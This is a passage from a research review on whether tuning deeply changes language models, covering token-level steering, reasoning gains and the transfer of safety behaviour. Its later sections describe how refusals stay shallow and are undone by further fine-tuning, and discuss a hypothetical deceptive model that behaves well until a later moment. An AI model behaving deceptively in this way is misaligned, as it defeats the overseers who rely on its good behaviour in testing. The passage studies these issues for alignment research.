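The same high rankings are good evidence that reinforcement learning mostly selects from steps that were already likely under the base model. The rare exceptions may still matter, since DAPO promoted unlikely tokens more often than SimpleRL did and produced the stronger model, though the two training methods also differed in other ways.

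Common function words, reasoning terms and fragments of equations often had a high divergence, while numerals and operators usually had a low one. Liu and colleagues similarly found that proxy-tuning affected the left side of an equation more than its result. But divergence also depended heavily on context. Even "the", one of the most frequent words at high-divergence positions, had a low divergence in most of its appearances, so a list of words cannot identify the decisions.

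### Can a small guide transfer long reasoning?

In both swapping experiments, the tuned model was as large as the base model. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues instead steered Qwen2.5-32B with a guide about one twenty-first its size, using the proxy-tuning formula in a method they call ThinkLogit. The guide, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had been trained on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

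The table compares the results with those of two 32-billion-parameter models that were tuned directly, S1.1-32B on 1,000 examples and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 800,000. All scores are percentages averaged over eight attempts.

| | Guide | Base | Steered | s1.1-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
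| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| GPQA | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 58.0 | 75.4 |
| Average | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 60.2 |

The average rose 7.5 points, from 35.0 to 42.5, which the paper reports as a 21.5 per cent relative gain. The gain was about five points when compared with the better of the guide and the base model on each test. On AIME 2025, the guide alone could explain almost all of the improvement.

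The results on GPQA and LiveCodeBench are better evidence for the hypothesis. The guide did much worse than the base model on both, yet steering added 4.9 and 5.8 points. Since the guide is so weak at science and programming, it probably supplied habits, such as going back to check a step, rather than the missing knowledge. The larger model could then put those habits to better use.

Direct tuning still did far better on every test. Part of the gap may come from errors the guide passed on, as may part of proxy-tuning's shortfall on grade-school arithmetic. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by training the guide further on problems where it and the large model gave different answers. This raised the relative gain to 24.2 per cent, but the training used only mathematics problems, and the programming score fell slightly.

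They also tried guides tuned by reinforcement learning. One had trained on a single mathematics problem, so it could hardly have learned much mathematics. It scored below the Qwen2.5-32B base model on both years of AIME, yet it raised that model's scores by 2.9 points, from 14.6 to 17.5 per cent in one year and from 8.3 to 11.2 in the other. Each gain is about seven more correct solutions in 240 attempts, too few to be sure of the effect. If the effect holds up, it will be better evidence for the hypothesis than the main result, because this guide had little to contribute except a way of working.

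Making the model write for longer was not enough. When Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues replaced the end of a response with "Wait" to force more reasoning, the model often looped and repeated its conclusion. Fixed insertions of "Wait" also failed on AIME.

### Supervised training shifts more tokens

Supervised training can also teach a model to reason, usually by having it imitate another model's solutions. It changes far more tokens than reinforcement learning does. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods by training Qwen3-14B-Base with each on the same mathematics problems. In supervised training, the model imitated correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, while in reinforcement learning it received only a reward for correct answers.

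Reinforcement learning produced a lower KL divergence from the base model than supervised training did, and it changed token rankings less. The words it shifted most included logical connectives such as "But" and "So". Supervised training shifted a wider range of words, many of which had little to do with the problem. *Sparse but Critical* reports the same contrast for Qwen2.5-32B, where supervised training raised the divergence throughout the response.

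If the number of shifted tokens measured how deeply training had changed a model, supervised training should have added more ability. In Huan and colleagues' experiment it added less:

| Average score | Base model | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The second row covers conversation, instruction following and similar tasks. On these tasks, supervised training shifted many tokens and substantially lowered scores, while reinforcement learning raised them slightly.

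The difference probably comes from how each method trains the model. Reinforcement learning rewards solutions the model writes itself, so it should do little to change words that don't affect the answer. Supervised training teaches the model to copy every word of someone else's solution, including habits of phrasing. The number of shifted tokens therefore doesn't show whether a change is superficial or important.

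### Can reinforcement learning widen what a model solves?

Even if tuning changes few tokens, those changes might let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested this by sampling hundreds of solutions to each of the 120 AIME problems. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Attempts | 1 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
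|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Tuned model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Base model with tuned model's tokens | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

The tuned model's lead over the base model disappeared at 256 attempts, as the sharpening view predicts. But the base model with swapped tokens solved more problems than either model alone. Its lead over the tuned model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly missed significance. Drawing whole responses from one model or the other did not produce this gain, solving only 61.5 per cent of problems at 256 attempts.

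One explanation is that reinforcement learning taught the model useful choices but also made its responses more alike, which hid part of the benefit. Across 16 responses, the tuned model produced an average of only 3.2 distinct openings, measured by the first 300 characters, compared with 15.6 for the base model and 9.7 with swapped tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that the loss of variety caused the difference, or that the tuned model found solutions the base model could never write.

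In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) argue that the order of the training stages explains much of the sharpening. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them from mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then applied reinforcement learning directly to some copies and after supervised training to others.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 per cent and increased the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. When supervised training came first, reinforcement learning still raised accuracy on the first attempt but slightly lowered the share solved in 32 attempts. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen solutions during supervised training, so reinforcement learning only had to refine them.

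Bansal and colleagues' evidence for widening is limited by the number of attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and their tuned model was still ahead at 64 attempts but had lost its lead by 256. In a test that stopped at 32, that result would also have looked like widening. Some of Bansal and colleagues' training runs on early copies also failed to improve, and the main results leave those runs out.

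The effect of reinforcement learning depended heavily on pretraining. It was less effective on the harder MATH problems until the model had trained on an added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning. Increasing the model to four billion parameters raised its scores but hardly changed how much it gained from reinforcement learning. The copies that solved more problems before tuning also tended to solve more afterwards. These results support the view that pretraining limits what tuning can achieve, even if tuning does more than make answers the base model can already produce more likely.

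### Predicting the gain from the base model

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests that both sides may be right about different base models, depending on whether, before tuning, the model ever writes a complete correct solution and whether it can carry out each step when asked separately. Reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional complete correct solution, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

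Qu tested the idea on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. The first moves the leading digit to the end, and the second adds three to the leading digit, going back to zero after nine. Applied in turn to 52718, they give 27185 and then 57185. Each problem required two to four operations in sequence.

Supervised training taught the three models each operation separately, and they performed both almost perfectly. But in 64 attempts, none of them solved any of the 150 problems that mixed the two. Two of the three still solved none after reinforcement learning, so knowing each operation was not enough for them to solve problems that needed both.

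The third, Gemma-3-1B, went from zero to 47.6 per cent on the first attempt. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, so the training had some successes to reinforce.

A little extra training could provide this starting point. After 100 examples of mixed problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6.4 per cent on the first attempt and 18.0 per cent within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then raised these figures to 45.2 and 48.2 per cent. After 300 examples, the model solved 89.3 per cent within 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, which then mainly made it more reliable.

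The results come from small models and an artificial task, so they may not carry over to mathematics. Qu also acknowledges that testing the steps separately has not yet been shown to improve predictions based on the model's success rate on the whole problem. Some models used the second operation correctly within solutions but failed when asked to perform it alone.

The Gemma result nevertheless shows how much the dispute depends on what "already had" means. The model failed 9,600 attempts at the test problems before reinforcement learning, so a user would reasonably say that it lacked the ability. A supporter of the sharpening view could point to the six training problems. Training draws so many samples that it can find successes most tests would miss. Zhang, Lu and colleagues' Qwen3-4B run drew about 470,000 responses, so a solution with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about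 47 times.

### When a few tokens are decisions

Reinforcement learning shifts few tokens, and Lin and colleagues found the same for chat tuning. Their conclusion, however, also depended on the shifted tokens being stylistic. "But" and "So" look stylistic in a list, yet choosing "But" in a proof can lead the model to question a result it would otherwise have built on.

The tuned model's choice of token also depends on the reasoning so far. Neither fixed rules nor the base model's own best guesses could replace these choices, which suggests that tuning taught the model something about when to check, continue or change course. In the experiment with Qwen3-4B, swapping in about 250 of the tuned model's tokens per solution nearly doubled accuracy. The small number of tokens therefore doesn't show that tuning changed only style, even though some of the gain came from opening with a word like "Alright",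 which adds no content.

The hypothesis also claims that a model's abilities come mostly from pretraining, and that part holds up better. The base model usually ranked the tuned model's choice among its top three, and it wrote most of each solution. Reinforcement learning also worked best on problems the base model could already solve occasionally. Most of the individual steps evidently came from pretraining, while tuning made the model much better at choosing among them.

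The update behind that improvement could still be small. Morris and colleagues' 13-parameter update could hardly store much mathematics, yet it raised an already tuned model's GSM8K score. If an update that small could also produce the AIME gains in a true base model, the ability to choose well would itself have come largely from pretraining, and tuning would mainly have activated it.

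## Does steering carry over safety behaviour and values?

Tuning seems to need to change a model much less to make it refuse a harmful request than to make it solve a competition problem. Proxy-tuning almost eliminated toxic continuations from the Llama-2 base models on ToxiGen, and two base models refused most harmful requests once their answers began with a few suitable words. Neither result shows that steering transfers values, because the tests covered only single replies to familiar kinds of prompt.

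### Why refusals transfer so easily

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that tuned models nearly always begin their refusals with the same few words. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2 7B chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of cases, and a tuned Gemma 7B model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7 per cent.

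They then made the base models start with a refusal phrase and write the rest unaided. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The tuned versions scored 0 and 2.1 per cent without a supplied opening, so the longest phrase made the base models about as safe as the tuned ones. Qi and colleagues point out that text that starts by declining a request naturally continues without fulfilling it, a pattern base models should already have learned in pretraining. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well.

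But every prompt in the test was harmful, and the phrase was added to every answer. The test therefore showed that the base models could continue a refusal, but didn't measure whether they could tell when to refuse. A decoder that began every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" would get the same score and be useless as an assistant.

In proxy-tuning, the refusal behaviour comes from the guide, and the offset can strongly affect the large model. If a refusal opens with a single token, and tuning raises a small model's probability of producing that token from 0.1 to 96 per cent, the odds of a refusal rise by a factor of about 24,000. With that offset, a large base model that would otherwise refuse once in 10,000 attempts would refuse 71 per cent of the time.

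However, the decision is limited by how well the small model understands the request. If the small model has not learned that two medicines are dangerous together, its offset is unlikely to favour a warning about them, though a directly tuned large model might give one.

Qi and colleagues also compared the tuned and base models' predictions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, even though the answers remained harmful throughout. Tuning had therefore mainly changed how the models began a response. Safety of this kind is easily weakened, even by well-meant further training.

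The training data may explain the pattern. People who write example answers do not normally start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model writes, and once the model has learned to refuse immediately, it rarely writes a harmful opening that could be penalised.

Qi and colleagues propose adding examples to the safety training data in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Training on these examples increased the tuned model's divergence from the base model at later token positions and often made its safety more robust. They also designed a training objective that limits how far later fine-tuning can shift the probabilities of the first tokens. If different examples can make safety training reach deeper, its shallowness comes from how developers trained these models, not from a limit on what tuning can teach.

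### Restoring refusals with a linear layer

Chen and colleagues tested whether a very simple component, the linear layer that turns a model's own top logits into an offset, could restore safety. They attached it to a copy of Llama-2 7B chat that further fine-tuning had made less safe.

| | Harmful responses on AdvBench | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0% | 46.5% |
| After further fine-tuning | 96% | 46.6% |
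| With Lin and colleagues' URIAL prompt | 93% | 45.9% |
| With the linear layer | 8% | 45.6% |

Chen and colleagues describe this as recovering 88 per cent of the alignment effect, but that figure appears to be the drop in percentage points. The recovery is 92 per cent of the 96 points lost.

A linear layer can hardly detect harmful requests on its own, but the logits it receives depend on the whole network's processing of the prompt. The degraded model's logits may still have differed between harmful and harmless requests, in which case the layer only had to use that difference to restore refusals. Or the layer may have made refusals more likely for all kinds of requests. AdvBench cannot separate these explanations because it contains only harmful requests, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions give a model little reason to refuse. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would be a better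 test.

### Mixing a helpful guide with a harmless one

An assistant that refuses everything is harmless but unhelpful, so developers have to balance the two aims. Ordinary tuning fixes the balance during training. Mitchell and colleagues used emulated fine-tuning to adjust it during generation, by combining the implicit rewards of two guides:

$$r_\lambda(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{harmless}}(x,y)$$

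A weight of $\lambda = 1$ uses only the helpful guide and $\lambda = 0$ only the harmless one. For a single token, the rule becomes

$$p = \text{softmax}\left(s_L + \lambda\, s_{\text{help}} + (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{harmless}} - s_-\right)$$

The decoder subtracts the small untuned model's logits $s_-$ once because the two weights add up to one.

Both guides started as Llama-2 7B. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one on the helpfulness part of an Anthropic dialogue dataset and the other on the harmlessness part. They used direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of responses without training a separate reward model.

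One of their example requests is for advice on stealing a neighbour's guitars. Suppose that the large base model can begin its reply only with "First" or "Sorry", and that the two are equally likely. If the helpful guide's offset raises "First" by 2 logits relative to "Sorry", and the harmless guide's raises "Sorry" by 3 relative to "First", the probability of "Sorry" is 95 per cent at $\lambda = 0$, 62 per cent at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 12 per cent at $\lambda = 1$.

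GPT-4 rated how helpful the responses were and judged how many were harmful. Varying $\lambda$ produced a smooth trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter base model with the 70-billion-parameter one improved the whole trade-off without further tuning, giving more helpful responses at a given level of harm. Mitchell and colleagues show this improvement on a graph but don't give a number for it.

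The preferences of two small models therefore had a useful effect on a model ten times their size, but the person running the decoder chose how much each preference should count. The offsets change with the request, but this weighting, set by $\lambda$, stays the same for a recipe, a medical question and a threat. Someone who cared about both helping and avoiding harm would presumably weigh the two differently from case to case.

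### Decoding under a safety limit

Another way to set the balance is to decide how much harm is acceptable and calculate the weight from that. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm. They look for the distribution with the highest reward, after the usual KL penalty, whose average cost stays within a limit $\tau$:

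$$\mathbb{E}\left[c(x,y)\right] \le \tau$$

The solution is a tilted distribution with the combined reward

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$$

Here $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the strength of the penalty on harm. Raising it never increases the average harm under the tilted distribution, so a simple search can find the smallest value that meets the limit. Chittepu and colleagues estimated this value from 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each, then chose one near the top of the estimate's uncertainty range.

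The models were Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, which the researchers had first fine-tuned to follow instructions, so this was not a test on true base models. The decoder chose the best of 20 responses. For Llama, the results at different limits were:

| Limit on average cost | Price on harm | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
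| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.0 | none found | not feasible |

A lower cost score means a safer response. Tightening the limit on this score from −4.25 to −4.5 raised the price tenfold, and the method could not meet a limit of −5. A decoder that only selects among a model's responses cannot return one safer than the safest the model generates.

Chittepu and colleagues compared methods on 1,024 test prompts, scoring the responses with separate reward (helpfulness) and cost (harm) models. With the calculated weight on harm, best-of-20 was more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and nearly as harmless. Safe RLHF, which tunes the model's weights under the same kind of limit on harm, had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. ARGS was less helpful than the unsteered model. The theory used to calculate the weight on harm covers only complete responses,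 so that weight is a rule of thumb for token-by-token methods such as ARGS.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the best-of-20 responses hardly changed as the penalty on harm varied. Chittepu and colleagues argue that the model tends to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality. Across all the methods, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised judges. This explanation is plausible, but the responses may also have changed too little for a general-purpose judge to detect.

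The limit applies to the average cost, which can hide rare failures. If 99 responses each had a cost of −4.2 and one had a cost of 10, the average would be −4.06, which is still within a limit of −4. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of limits on the average.

### Answers to disputed questions

How an assistant handles a disputed question may reveal more about its values than a refusal does. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* distinguishes distributional pluralism, in which different samples from a model express different views, from Overton pluralism, in which a single answer sets out several views.

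The study collected five answers to each of 434 disputed questions from Llama-2 7B and its chat version, and GPT-4 classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no", while most of the chat model's were "both". The chat model's position also varied less between answers to the same question. Its answers were about 11 times as long as the base model's and shared more words with one another, with an average overlap of 0.36 compared with 0.17.

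The overlap is the number of word stems that two answers share, divided by the number of distinct stems across the two. It is 1 when the answers use the same set of stems and 0 when they have no stems in common.

Samples varied less after tuning, but tuning did not seem to have suppressed useful information. On a second set of 50 open-ended questions, a base model's answer tended to be unhelpful when it contained something missing from the chat model's answer.

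Still, changing an answer from "yes" or "no" to "both" changes what it claims as well as how it sounds. One of the disputed questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and an even-handed answer to that would be less accurate than a plain "no". Habitually presenting both sides is therefore a substantive choice, even if the base model could already write such answers.

To see how closely a base model could imitate its tuned version, the study put the tuned model's answers to three similar questions in the prompt, together with a short summary of its answer to the question itself. For Llama-2, the results were:

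| | Open-ended questions | Disputed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between base and tuned answers | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Word overlap among the tuned model's own answers | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4's rating of the match, from 0 to 2 | 1.73 | 1.40 |

The comparison seems to favour the base model, because the first row uses the closest of five answers while the second row averages over pairs. Even so, the match was weaker on the disputed questions, where the tuned model's stance matters most.

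The study covered only English questions and models of up to 7 billion parameters. According to the paper, the results do not show that tuned models will handle diverse viewpoints well in high-stakes settings.

### Good behaviour and good values

Holding a value involves acting on it in situations that no test has covered. A perfect safety-test score is weaker evidence than it looks, even for similar prompts. If a model gives no harmful response to 330 prompts, its true failure rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as 0.9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. It is even weaker evidence of how the model would respond to other kinds of prompt.

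The forum post *MetaAI*, a critique of LIMA, argues that a few good examples cannot guarantee good behaviour. It treats a base model as a mixture of the characters who might have written its training text, some of them harmful or dishonest. Fine-tuning on good answers makes characters who would give such answers more likely. But a deceptive character who behaves well until some later moment would give the same answers, so fine-tuning on them does not make that character less likely.

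Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. Let $G$ be a well-motivated character, $D$ a deceptive one and $E$ the examples:

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(D \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid D)} \cdot \frac{P(G)}{P(D)}$$

If both characters would produce the examples with equal probability, the first fraction on the right is one, and the odds between them stay the same however many examples there are. The argument depends on the deceptive character imitating the well-motivated one almost perfectly, though. If the deceptive character had a 1 per cent chance of giving itself away in each example, 1,000 examples would favour the well-motivated character by a factor of about 23,000. The argument also assumes that fine-tuning works like updating beliefs about characters, which may be only roughly true.

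One reader objected that the superficial alignment hypothesis never claimed to eliminate bad responses. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* replies that its argument targets LIMA's corollary that a small set of examples can "sufficiently" tune a model. It concedes that LIMA doesn't define "sufficiently" and may have meant a much lower standard, such as responding safely 80 per cent of the time. The argument doesn't refute the hypothesis under that standard.

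The reply also concedes that the argument does not extend to reinforcement learning from human feedback or to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback based on written principles. The stated reason is that these methods make the model something other than a text predictor. This may concede too much, because a deceptive character who behaved well throughout reinforcement learning would earn the same reward as a sincere one.

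Another reader of the post noted that "99.7 per cent aligned" could mean either that 99.7 per cent of responses are good or that there is a 99.7 per cent chance that the model will be safe whatever anyone asks it. Under the first meaning, a model would have a 95 per cent chance of giving at least one bad response in 1,000, if failures were independent. Safety benchmarks measure something like the share of good responses, but claims about a model's values require evidence of something closer to the second meaning.

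Steering has the same problem, because the logit offset carries over changes in the guide's predictions whether they come from a sincere disposition or from a habit that holds only on familiar prompts. The large base model also has its own mixture of characters, which the guide's tuning did not change.

The main steering experiments did not test for the difference. Liu and colleagues measured toxicity and truthfulness in single answers, and Mitchell and colleagues kept only single-turn dialogues. Neither group tested whether a steered model made sound moral judgements, stayed honest under pressure from a user, or kept to its principles during a long task.

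A suitable experiment would give the same dilemmas to the guide, the steered model and a directly tuned large model. Some dilemmas would be unlike anything in the tuning data, and each conversation would run for many turns. The most informative cases would be those the guide misjudges because it lacks knowledge that the large base model has. If the steered model acted well in those cases, steering would have transferred a concern that the large model could apply using its own knowledge. If it repeated the guide's mistakes, steering would have transferred only the guide's reactions.
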